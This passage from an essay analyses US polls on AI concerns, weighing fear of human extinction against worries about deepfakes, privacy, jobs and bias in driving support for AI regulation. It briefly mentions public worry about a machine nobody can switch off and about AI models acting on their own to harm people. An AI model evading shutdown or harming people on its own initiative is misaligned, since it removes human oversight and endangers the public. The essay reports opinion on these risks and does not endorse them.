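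When pollsters ask about particular harms, more people usually worry about ordinary ones than about extinction. In the YouGov poll, 81% were at least somewhat concerned about deepfakes, 81% about privacy, 76% about jobs and 65% about AI reinforcing social biases, compared with 45% for the end of the human race. This supports Matthew Adelstein's reply to Sacks that most people's fears about AI aren't the billionaires' fears. Some other answers are ambiguous. The 80% who worried about a decline in human oversight could have been thinking of automated decisions at a benefits office or of a machine nobody can switch off.

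A second survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covered mostly the same people in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in their area had risen from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI's overall impact to be negative had gone from 42% to 39%, a change too small to be meaningful. Growing pessimism about AI therefore doesn't explain the increased opposition to data centres.

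Another, simpler reason to distrust the inference is that nearly everyone wants some rules, so learning that a particular person does tells us almost nothing about what else she believes. Gallup found that 80% of American adults, including 79% of Republicans, would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The advocacy group Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) dates this poll to September 2025 and adds that 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules.

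### Where fear of extinction does seem to count

Many people worry about both extinction and present harms. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why anyone should have to choose between them. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Kamala Harris took a similar position around the British AI summit in November 2023. She called the existential threats "profound" and then spoke about people already harmed by faulty or discriminatory AI.

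Fear of extinction may also make people more supportive of rules in general. In the first Annenberg survey, support for regulation rose steadily with pessimism, and people who feared extinction were probably no exception. But the fear need not be the cause. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who distrusts those companies might well conclude that their products are dangerous and, separately, that the government should watch them. An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's could distinguish between these explanations if it also measured support for a specific rule, such as an audit of hiring software.

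The polls mostly cover rules that could help prevent a catastrophe. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% would require companies to disclose safety tests of their most powerful systems and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. Fear of extinction is an obvious reason to support either rule, but hardly a reason to require a shop to disclose that its help line is a chatbot. None of these surveys covered that kind of disclosure.

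Even for powerful systems, most people want milder rules than one would expect if they were convinced AI would kill them. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September, at the height of the alarm over Coxon's post, that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted development to slow down rather than stop.
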